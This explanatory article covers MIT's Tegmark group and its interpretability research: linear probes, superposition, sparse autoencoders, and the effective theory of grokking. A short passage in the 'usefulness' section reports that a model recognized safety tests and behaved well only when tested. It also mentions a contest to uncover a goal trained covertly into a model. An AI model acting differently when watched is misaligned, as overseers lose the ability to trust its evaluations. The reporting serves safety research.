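# The Tegmark lab at MIT: physics-style research on how neural networks learn and represent the world

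## The lab and the concepts needed to follow its work

The Tegmark AI Safety Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and most other current AI. Its leader, Max Tegmark, is a physicist who came to the subject from cosmology. The group works mainly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by the internal parts and steps that produce it. Like physicists, its members expect that a simple law, or a shape one could draw, may underlie the millions or billions of numbers in a network. Between 2022 and 2025 they reported quite a few such laws and shapes, including a rough map of the world inside a language model and numbers arranged along a helix. Researchers disagree, sometimes within the group itself, about how much these findings explain.

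### From cosmology to neural networks

Tegmark made his name in cosmology and wrote two best-selling books. In 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear war, synthetic biology and AI (Wiblin and Harris, 2022, interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...*). His machine-learning papers started a little later. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* page lists 37 publications, the earliest from 2017.

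By 2020 Tegmark had a slogan for the research, "intelligible intelligence". He illustrated it in *AI for physics & physics for AI* (Tegmark, 2020), a talk at MIT, with a network that his group had trained to play the Atari game Breakout. The network played well, and the group knew every one of its 867,488 adjustable numbers, but he told the audience that the list was "completely useless" as an explanation of how it played.

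The same talk described AI Feynman, a program that he and Silviu-Marian Udrescu wrote to find the formula behind a table of data. The program first trains a network to imitate the unknown formula, then runs experiments on the network. If the output depends on two of the variables only through their ratio, the program replaces their two columns with a single column for the ratio and starts again on the smaller problem. If the formula splits into two factors, it solves each separately. The program recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while the best earlier software recovered 71. On 20 harder equations, it recovered 18 and the earlier software recovered 3. It worked because formulas that physicists care about tend to have symmetries and to split into simpler parts. The group's later work relies on a similar assumption about the insides of networks,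 where it is much less obviously justified.

Ziming Liu, who joined as a doctoral student in February 2021, says in AIVO's interview *AI + Science* that he and Tegmark began with AI for physics, then switched to the physics of AI because they thought there was more left to discover in AI. The US National Science Foundation was funding an institute for AI and physics across MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts. *Deep Learning + Deep Thinking = Deeper Understanding* (Williams and Thaler, 2023) describes a joint project there between Tegmark's group and a team of particle physicists. The project used two standard tools of physics, effective theories and phase diagrams, to study how networks learn. An effective theory is a simplified model that keeps only the few variables thought to govern a phenomenon. A phase diagram is the kind of chart that shows at which temperatures and pressures water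 is ice, liquid or steam. In his thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science* (2025), Liu calls his own simplified models "spherical cows", after an old joke about the unrealistic assumptions physicists make to get an answer.

The group gives three motivations, each more ambitious than the last: to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. A guarantee would mean extracting what a network has learned and rebuilding it in a form that allows formal proof of how it will behave. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Tegmark compares this to spaceflight, where engineers put equations of motion they can check into the rocket's computer instead of handing the rocket to a black box. On his page at the Future of Life Institute, he says he would trust a superintelligent system only if he could prove it beneficial. Few of the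 group's papers get near this third aim. The exceptions include *DafnyBench*, a benchmark for formal software verification, and *Opening the AI Black Box*, which is about distilling learned algorithms into code.

### Members and main papers

The group's website lists five students under Tegmark. Liu finished his physics doctorate in 2025, with work on delayed generalization and more readable network designs. Eric Michaud, a mathematics graduate from Berkeley, was a physics doctoral student from 2021 to 2025 and is best known for a theory of why larger networks perform better. David Baek started a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science in September 2023 and works on the geometry of what networks represent. In May 2025, Josh Engels completed the master's thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, and Subhash Kantamneni completed *Towards AI Safety via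 Interpretability and Oversight*, also a master's thesis.

Tegmark also supervised two master's theses in 2024, Isaac Liao's *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* and Vedang Lad's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*. Wes Gurnee, lead author on the paper about maps and timelines, collaborated with Tegmark but was not his student. Gurnee's thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025), lists Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT's Operations Research Center as his advisor.

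The main papers, by year of formal publication (drafts often circulated a year earlier):

- 2022: *Towards Understanding Grokking*, an effective theory of grokking, the case where a network fits its training data early and generalizes to unseen data only much later.
- 2023: *Omnigrok*, which ties grokking to the overall size of a network's weights. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud's theory. *The Clock and the Pizza*, on two different ways networks learn to do the same sum.
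- 2024: *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Gurnee and Tegmark, and *The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Tegmark.
- 2025: *KAN*, a new network design. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, on circular patterns for days and months. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a skeptical test of a popular tool. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*.

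Up to 2023 the subjects were mostly small networks on artificial tasks. After that, language models took over.

### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers by multiplying, adding and applying some simple nonlinear rule. Here is a very small one, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes two values,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

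and its second layer adds them, so the output is h₁ + h₂. For inputs 3 and 5, the first layer gives (0, 2) and the output is 2. The fixed multipliers (1 and −1, then −1 and 1, then 1 and 1) are the weights. The list (0, 2) is the first layer's activation for this input, and each entry in it belongs to one neuron. With six weights, anyone can see what the network does: it computes the distance between its inputs. Interpretability researchers want to be able to say something similar about networks with billions.

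A training program sets those weights, which Tegmark likes to call knobs. It starts with random weights and measures how wrong the network's outputs are with a number called the loss. If the right answer is 2 and the network gives 5, the squared-error loss is 9. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times.

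A network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorizing the answers, so researchers hold back some examples as test data to check whether it has learned the underlying rule. Take modular addition, which is addition that wraps around as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, and there are 144 possible sums. If a network is trained on 100 of them and only memorizes the answers, it will get most of the other 44 wrong, whereas a network that has found the rule will get all 144 right. Researchers like this task, usually with a bigger clock, because they can list every possible question and because the rule is easy to picture. If the numbers are placed around a circle, adding is the same as rotating.

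The last piece of arithmetic is the power law, the usual form of claims about how error falls as networks grow. It says that

error = C × N^(−α),

where N is the size of the network and C and α are constants. If α is 0.5, a network four times as large makes half the error. If α is 0.1, halving the error takes a network 1,024 times as large. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, either relation is a straight line with slope −α.

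### Activations and directions in a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer then reads these lists and adds something to them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the lists after layer ℓ are

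h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

leaving out some rescaling. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the list at "Tower" begins as it would for any tower, and attention can add the fact that "Eiffel" came before. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since it is a sum, they can ask what each component put into it.

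Often no single number in such a list holds a given piece of knowledge, so researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of activation values. In a made-up example, a model's activations might have only two entries, with (6, 3) for Oslo, (1, 3) for Cairo and (4, −3) for Nairobi. Neither entry alone sorts the cities from north to south. But 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second gives 6, 3 and 0. Multiplied by ten, these results are close to the cities' real latitudes of about 60, 30 and −1 degrees. Latitude would then be a feature, a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. The encoding would be linear because a single direction is enough to read it off.

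### Why a successful probe is not enough

Researchers don't know the direction in advance, so they find it by fitting a linear probe. They collect activations for many place names, look up the true latitudes, and use linear regression to find the weights that best predict latitude from the activations. They then test the probe on names that were not used in the fit, because a probe with 4,000 weights can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly even when the activations contain no information about latitude. The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variation that the predictor explains. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean.

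A high probe score shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In the distance network above, a probe on the first layer can compute h₁ − h₂, which always equals x₁ − x₂. The probe therefore recovers which input is larger, and by how much, with an R² of 1. But the network's output is h₁ + h₂, which is the same whichever input is larger. The signed difference is a by-product of how the first layer computes the distance, and the second layer discards it.

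An intervention, which means changing the activations while the network runs and watching the output, settles whether the network uses the difference that the probe reads. With inputs 3 and 5, the activation is (0, 2). Adding 1 to the first entry and subtracting 1 from the second gives (1, 1). The probe's reading moves from −2 to 0, as if the inputs were equal, but the output stays at 2. Adding 1 to both entries of the original activation leaves the probe's reading unchanged, but the output rises to 4. Together, these results show that the network uses the sum and ignores the difference.

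Language models are large enough to carry a lot of this unused information. A model's activation at a word identifies the word, so a probe may well be able to recover how many letters it has, whether or not anything later in the model depends on spelling. A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with its target, such as the language a place name comes from. *Perturbation* (2026), a paper on finding representations in language models, uses the term faithfulness for distinguishing representations that the model uses from structure that the analysis creates.

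Interventions are better evidence, but they can also mislead. They can push a model into states it would never otherwise reach, and the resulting effects can be weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. For example, the activation (1, 1) never occurs when the distance network runs normally, because at least one of the two entries is always 0. A successful intervention may also have found only one of several routes to a behavior. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers can find a direction that makes a chatbot more or less likely to turn down a request, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere or in other ways.

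### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much of this work is harder because not every feature has its own neuron. Gurnee found some neurons in full-scale language models that respond to a single concept and others that respond to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation for the second kind is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

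Two numbers can hold three features this way. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 from the center of a page, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation is the first arrow. Reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so treating negative readings as "absent" gives the right answer for all three features. But features interfere with each other when they occur together. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is. The method therefore works well only if most features are absent most of the time. This is plausible for language, since few sentences involve both Cairo and carburetors.

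A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, and it approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary whose entries are directions. Given the activation at the word "Tuesday", it might return 4.1 times entry 812 plus 1.3 times entry 9,307 and leave the other 16,000 or so entries at zero. Training penalizes both a poor match between the sum and the original activation and the use of too many entries. A person or another language model then examines the texts that activate entry 812, finds that they all mention weekdays, and labels the entry "weekdays".

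Unlike a probe, this method can find things the researcher didn't think to look for. But it is trained only to produce short, accurate sums of dictionary entries, so those entries may not be the units the model itself uses to compute.

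## The main views on whether networks contain simple structure

Probes and sparse autoencoders nearly always find some pattern in a network. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are part of how the network works, and about how much it matters if they are. Tegmark started out optimistic that networks contain simple structure, and he argued for this view on physical grounds before his group did most of its interpretability work.

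### Compact structure that can be written down

The optimists' argument starts from how much networks can do with relatively few weights. If each pixel takes one of 256 values, there are 256^1,000,000 possible grayscale pictures with a million pixels. A list giving the probability that each picture shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with a few million weights recognize cats quite well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) call this a "swindle" and credit physics for its success. They argue that networks can handle only a tiny fraction of all conceivable functions, but that the world produces data from much the same fraction.

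One of Lin and colleagues' examples is a microphone that records air pressure at successive moments. Suppose there are 1,000 readings, and the logarithm of a recording's probability is a quadratic polynomial in them. This polynomial has 501,501 coefficients. They count only 2,000 if only neighboring moments affect each other directly, and 3 if the rule is also the same at every moment.

Networks are well suited to such functions. A polynomial needs only addition, which a network does anyway, and multiplication, which takes four neurons. For a smooth nonlinear rule σ whose second derivative at zero is σ₂,

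uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ₂)

when u and v are small. With the exponential function as σ, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.0202, and the true product is 0.02. Depth makes this much cheaper. Multiplying 20 numbers in a single hidden layer takes about a million neurons (2²⁰), but a deep network can multiply them two at a time with roughly 80. Lin and colleagues think deep networks do well on real data for a similar reason, namely that the world produces its data in a series of simple steps. By their account, the 32 constants of particle physics fix the probability of every possible picture of a galaxy.

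All this shows that a small network for such a task could exist, but not that training finds it. Lin and colleagues warn that a trained network's weights may be a poor guide to whether the law behind its data is simple, because data is limited and training doesn't always reach the best solution. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) goes further and argues that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work.

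AI Feynman, the lab's equation finder, relied on the same kind of simplicity. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) illustrates this with Newton's law of gravity. The program received a table with values of the force and of nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates.

1. It used the units. The two sides of an equation must have matching units, so the program could replace the nine inputs with six plain ratios, such as a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁.
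2. It trained a network on the new table and used it to look for symmetries. Adding the same amount to both members of a pair of inputs left the output unchanged for two pairs. The program replaced each of these pairs with its difference, g or h, which left four inputs.
3. It checked whether the function split into factors, and found that a separated from the rest.
4. It fitted a polynomial to each factor, after turning the second one upside down.

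In these variables, the law is a / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²]. The check for factors uses the fact that if f(x, y) is a product of a function of x and a function of y, then f(x, y) = f(x, c) × f(k, y) / f(k, c) for any constants k and c. For example, if f = xy, k = 2 and c = 3, the right-hand side at x = 5 and y = 7 is 15 × 14 / 6 = 35, which is correct. The sum f = x + y fails the check because the right-hand side at the same point is 8 × 9 / 5 = 14.4, while the correct value is 12. The program needs a network to estimate the values of f because the table rarely contains the exact points the check requires.

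Udrescu and Tegmark tuned the program on the 100 textbook equations, so its perfect score on them is less impressive than it sounds. Its score of 18 out of 20 on harder equations is a fairer result, because they chose those equations only after fixing the settings. Without the units step, the program still solved 93 of the 100 textbook equations. On another test set, made up mostly of rather arbitrary combinations of elementary functions, it solved 66.7%, compared with 48.9% for the best earlier software. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute its lower score on this set to the lack of symmetries and separable parts to exploit.

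The tables were also artificial, with little or no noise. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise and searches for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies the program to real measurements of the Moon's motion, notes that such methods still depend on experts to prepare the data and especially to choose the coordinates. More importantly for interpretability, AI Feynman uses only its network's inputs and outputs, so its success is evidence about formulas in physics and only very indirectly about weights and activations.

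A more recent version of the physics approach concentrates on training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that networks are complicated but nothing in them is hidden, because researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights and can record every weight at every step. The 14 authors, who include Michaud, call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Like the theory of gases, it would predict averages and leave out most individual parts.

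One of their examples is the curvature of the loss. For a single weight w with loss ½sw², where s is the curvature, a training step of size η replaces w with (1 − ηs)w. If ηs is 1.5, w flips sign and halves at each step. If ηs is 2.5, it flips sign and grows by half, so training diverges. The boundary is s = 2/η. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

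Simon and colleagues cite four other kinds of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, and others become easier to analyze as their width goes to infinity. Engineers can use theory to carry training settings over from small models to large ones. And networks that different teams train on different data, even on images and on text, often end up with similar representations, though how similar depends on the measure. They acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the exponent of a scaling law from scratch in realistic settings. They also expect their mechanics to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and leave those to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. Their case for regularities in training is strong, but it only indirectly supports claims about what a particular direction in a language model represents.

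### Patterns that come from the text or the probe

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, accepts that probes work but doubts that their success shows much about what a model computes. His explanation starts from the linguist J. R. Firth's remark that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Writers use many of the same words for places in the same region because those places share a language, culture and climate. They also describe historical figures in the vocabulary of each figure's era. A model that has learned which words go together will therefore have similar activations for neighboring cities. A probe can then recover a rough map from those activations, even if nothing in the model functions as a map.

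To test this, Barenholtz used static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each name or sentence by averaging its words' lists. No network processes the sentence, so anything a probe recovers from the average was available from word associations alone. Much of the published decoding of place, time, pain and emotion also works on these lists. Barenholtz regards them as a lower bound on what word associations can do, because "sharp" gets the same list in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

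The argument also weakens a common safeguard, which is to look for emotions in a model using stories that never name the emotion. A story about grief that avoids the word "grief" still shares much of its vocabulary with other stories about grief, and static embeddings pass this test too. Probes can also learn during training to succeed by picking up superficial regularities, and Barenholtz cites work on this going back to 2019.

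He concedes that language models beat the word lists on several tests, sometimes by a wide margin, and that his comparison doesn't address experiments that change a model's activations and watch its behavior. He concludes that a good probe score alone isn't enough to distinguish a representation of a property from word associations. That seems right, and it applies to any probe result published without a baseline like the word lists.

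### Real structure, but plural and spread out

Other researchers think that networks do contain real mechanisms but doubt that these come in neatly separate parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks don't divide cleanly into neurons, attention components or layers, and that a single representation may span several layers. Tegmark and Michaud are co-authors, but the paper states that its claims don't necessarily reflect every author's views.

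Structure spread across a network is hard to study even with interventions. In a hypothetical network, three parts each compute a city's latitude, and a later part takes the middle value. For Oslo, all three give 60. If a researcher sets any one of them to 0, the middle value is still 60. A researcher who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

Real networks behave similarly when other parts compensate for a disabled one, which researchers call self-repair. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) list self-repair among the reasons their team at Google DeepMind considers near-complete reverse-engineering still far out of reach. They also cite superposition across layers and the error that remains when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, which they say "shows no signs of going away". Current systems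 are even harder to reverse-engineer because they use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, so one answer may depend on thousands of passes through the network.

On this view, small tasks are misleading. A single rule covers all 144 sums on a 12-hour clock, so training has a short rule to find (though networks have learned more than one method even for modular addition). But no rule derives the capital of Norway from the capital of Peru. A model has to store such facts more or less one by one, and a full account of its answers would be about as long as the list of facts. Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, similarly observe that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people use deep learning for it.

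This is a good reason to doubt that a whole language model has a short description, but a weaker reason to doubt that parts of it do. The mechanism that looks up a stored fact could be simple even if the facts are not, and a model could contain one orderly map among many irregular associations.

### Usefulness as the test

Nanda and colleagues focus instead on what an explanation is useful for. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda had stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering. He said that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help if other safety methods filled the gaps. The team now wants researchers to demonstrate each project's usefulness on a "proxy task", a concrete problem on today's models that stands in for one expected later. It also wants them to try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the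 model's written reasoning.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers took a direction from the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that researchers can do useful safety work without completely understanding a model.

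Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to break models down into understandable components, and that it now favors work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

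In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to DeepMind's change of course, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance, let alone benefits within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. Nanda and colleagues accept curiosity-driven work but want it to end in a test that could fail. They also admit that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a badly designed test but miss real deception.

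### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about whether a model uses the patterns that probes find. Barenholtz's position would be stronger if word lists matched language models on fine detail, such as the order of cities within a country, and if changing the supposed map had no effect on the model's answers. The optimists' position would be stronger if moving the model's representation of Oslo ten degrees south along the latitude direction changed its answers about the city's winters, daylight and distance from Rome to match. A map learned entirely from word statistics could also pass that test, because where a pattern came from is a separate question from whether the model uses it. People on both sides sometimes confuse the two questions.

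Another test is how fast descriptions grow as they cover more networks or larger ones. If researchers retrain a network from a new random start, or train one ten times as large, and the same short account still predicts its behavior, then compact structure is more than a quirk of small tasks. If every new network needs its own account, or much of the behavior stays unexplained however long the account gets, then the structure has many parts and is spread out. For theories of training, Simon and colleagues propose the stricter test of predicting a scaling law's exponent before anyone trains the models.

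The easiest question to settle is whether an explanation beats simpler tools, because researchers can test this with a contest. Nanda and colleagues describe a contest in which one team trained a hidden goal into a model and another team, which was not told the goal, tried to find it. If people with a detailed account of the model's mechanisms regularly beat people who used only prompts and simple steering, that would support both the optimists and the pragmatists. Regular losses would give the pragmatists good reason to work on other things, though the mechanisms might still be real.

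## The effective theory of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97, writing each number as an arbitrary symbol, and kept the other half for testing. The network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but did little better than chance on the test problems for about 100,000 steps. It then began to improve, and near step one million it got almost all the test problems right.

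How long this takes depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the full table. With around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data added 40–50% to the median time. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Compared with most other changes, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the networks needed. For one irregular formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized their training examples, even with 95% of the table.

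Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, tried to explain why networks generalize on such tables at all, why learning time rises sharply as data becomes scarce, and what causes the delay. Their explanation, based on how a network arranges the numbers internally, works well for the first two questions but much less well for the delay.

### Why generalization needs parallelograms

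Liu and colleagues mostly studied a toy model. Each number from 0 to p − 1 gets a vector, a short list of values that training can change. To work out i + j, the model adds the two vectors and passes the result to a decoder, a small ordinary network that produces the answer:

answer = Dec(E_i + E_j).

The task is plain addition, without wrapping around. Since i + j and j + i count as one example, there are p(p + 1)/2 examples, or 55 for p = 10.

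The decoder receives only the sum of the two vectors. If two pairs of numbers have the same vector sum, the decoder has to give them the same answer, so an answer learned for one pair carries over to the other. Geometrically, E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n means that the four points are the corners of a parallelogram.

Take the numbers 0 to 3, and suppose the training set contains 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Both equal 3. If the decoder gets both right and never gives the same answer to two different inputs, the inputs must be equal:

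E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂.

The step from 2 to 3 is therefore the same as the step from 0 to 1. This doesn't answer anything new yet, because both sums were in the training set. But suppose the set also contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, so that E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁. Subtracting this equation from the one above gives E₃ − E₂ = E₂ − E₁, or

E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂.

If the network has also trained on 2 + 2, it can now answer 1 + 3 without having trained on it. For example, if the vectors are single numbers with E₀ = 1 and E₁ = 3, then E₂ must be 5 and E₃ must be 7 to satisfy the equations. The decoder has learned from 2 + 2 to output "4" when its input is 10, and 1 + 3 also gives it 10.

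The sum 2 + 3 gives 12. If that sum is missing from the training set, the network can't work out the answer, because no other pair of these numbers adds up to 5. With p = 10, the same is true of 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9. Liu and colleagues' claim that evenly spaced vectors give perfect generalization is therefore slightly too strong.

They measure the arrangement with a representation quality index (RQI), the share of all possible parallelograms that the vectors form. For the numbers 0 to 3, the possible parallelograms are 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. The first and last are flat, with one number halfway between two others. If the four vectors are the single values 1, 3, 5 and 7, they form all three parallelograms and the RQI is 1. If they are 1, 3, 5 and 8, they form only the first and the RQI is 1/3. Random vectors almost always have an RQI of 0. Liu and colleagues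 also used the parallelograms to predict which sums a trained network should get right. For p = 10 and vectors of a single number, the predicted accuracy agreed well with the measured accuracy.

### The effective loss and the critical amount of data

To describe how the vectors get into line, Liu and colleagues dropped the decoder and wrote an equation for the vectors alone. For every two training examples with the same answer, they take the gap between the vector sums. The effective loss is the average squared gap, divided by the overall size of the vectors:

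ℓ_eff = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / Z, where Z = Σ_k |E_k|².

Each vector moves in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, dE_i/dt = −∂ℓ_eff/∂E_i. Dividing by Z keeps Z constant as the vectors move, so they can't close every gap by shrinking to zero.

In the simplest case, the training set contains only 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, and there is one gap, g = E₀ + E₃ − E₁ − E₂. When g is small, it follows

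dg/dt = −(8/Z) g,

so it shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time. With more examples there are many gaps, and closing one can widen another. But the vectors' arrangement always splits into independent patterns, each of which fades as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ, called an eigenvalue. Two patterns have λ = 0 and never fade, because shifting all the vectors together or stretching the spacing between them leaves every equation true. The slowest of the others, with eigenvalue λ₃, sets the learning time:

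steps ≈ 1 / (λ₃ × learning rate of the vectors).

If λ₃ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.001, this period is 10,000 steps. The slowest pattern shrinks to about 37% of its original size after one period and to 5% after three. In the example Liu and colleagues plotted, the vectors took about three periods to become evenly spaced, both in the theory and in a trained network.

With too few examples, a third pattern also has λ = 0, and nothing forces the vectors into a line. Ten numbers need eight independent equations, since only the shift and the stretch may stay free. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set supplies these equations and found that it rises sharply around 40% of the data, or 22 of the 55 sums. A rough count explains the rise. If k training sums have the same answer, they supply k − 1 equations. On average, 16 random sums supply fewer than five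 equations, 22 supply about eight, and 28 supply 12 or 13, though some of these are redundant.

In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 also changed abruptly near 40%. This agreement is the theory's best result, because nobody adjusted the prediction to fit the networks. Above the threshold, more data gave a larger λ₃ and faster learning, as Power and colleagues had observed. The theory matched this trend but did not accurately predict the number of steps.

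### Four phases of learning

To study the delay itself, Liu and colleagues trained the toy model with many combinations of settings, using separate learning rates for the vectors and the decoder. They sorted the runs into four phases by when accuracy passed 90%, with a limit of 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Passes 90% on training data | Passes 90% on test data | Where it occurs in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
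| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later | Vectors learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but later than that | Between comprehension and memorization |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Fast decoder with little weight decay |
| Confusion | No | No | Fast decoder with heavy weight decay |

A flexible decoder that learns fast can fit the right answers to badly arranged vectors, which leaves little error to move them. One that learns very slowly gives the vectors time to line up, but the whole network then takes a long time to learn. These runs trained on 45 of the 55 sums, about twice the critical number. Some still ended in memorization, so enough data makes a good arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

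Smaller starting vectors and larger batches (the sets of examples used in each training step) both favored comprehension, while weight decay on the vectors made little difference. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, some weight decay on the decoder sped up generalization considerably, which it had not done in the toy model. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cut the transformer's learning time to below 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

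Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is probably a symptom of badly chosen settings. They may be right, but removing the delay does not necessarily make networks learn faster. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), changing the scale of the initial weights eliminated grokking on modular addition, but the networks took longer to generalize.

### What Liu and colleagues derived and what they assumed

The parallelogram results are theorems if the network fits its training data perfectly and the decoder never gives the same answer for two different inputs. The critical share follows from them by counting. The effective loss has weaker support. Liu and colleagues assumed its form and supported it with a derivation for a purely linear decoder that hardly changes while the vectors move. They added the division by Z without deriving it. Their formula for the learning time also omits a term from Z that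 hardly matters once the gaps are small but could matter early in training. Simon and colleagues accept such interim assumptions in a theory of training, but want researchers to eventually explain them from first principles.

The larger problem for a theory of grokking is that its equations leave out the decoder, which is the part of the network that memorizes. They predict how long the vectors take to line up but not how long the network takes to fit its training data, so they can't predict the delay between the two. The phase diagrams show the delay, but they plot measurements rather than the theory's predictions.

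The assumption about the decoder also breaks down for modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, (k + 1) + 0 and k + 1 have the same answer for every k, so E_(k+1) − E_k would always have to equal E₁ − E₀. Twelve equal steps around the clock lead back to the start, which is possible only if each step has length zero. All 12 numbers would then share one vector, and the network couldn't tell them apart. A network that solves the task must therefore have a decoder that ignores some differences between its inputs. Liu and colleagues found that their networks placed the numbers on a circle, and suggested replacing ordinary distance with one that depends on the decoder, but they did not develop this version. (Which algorithm networks use on the circle is a dispute of its own.)

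They had some success beyond addition. For rearrangements of three objects, they replaced the vectors with matrices and found a sharp change when 50% of the data was used for training. The networks did at least as well as the parallelogram theory predicted, and sometimes better, which suggests they can also generalize in some other way. They also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training on 1,000 images instead of 50,000, enlarging the initial weights, and lowering the threshold for test accuracy to 60%. The delay evidently isn't limited to arithmetic, but this experiment didn't test the parallelogram theory.

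Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, extended the approach to relations among 30 items, such as "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3". There are 900 ordered pairs, and each provides at most one bit of information. Sorting 30 items into three groups takes about 48 bits, so the network needs at least 48 examples, or 5% of the data. Putting 30 items in order takes about 108 bits, or at least 12% of the data. Trained networks roughly followed these estimates but needed somewhat more data.

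Their account of learning rates is less convincing. In their equations, whether two vectors that belong together meet depends on the ratio of the vectors' learning rate to the decoder's. They report that networks generalize when the product of the two rates is below about 10⁻⁷ and count this as confirmation, but taken at face value, this result contradicts their formula.

### What later work kept and replaced

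Later papers support the idea that grokking depends on how the vectors are arranged. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), freezing the vectors at their random starting values suppressed grokking. When the vectors were free to change, a pattern began to appear among them at about the time the network finished memorizing, before test accuracy rose. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a measure of the representation improved gradually throughout training in all six combinations of task and network. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), restricting a network to fit the symmetries of modular addition greatly shortened or removed the delay.

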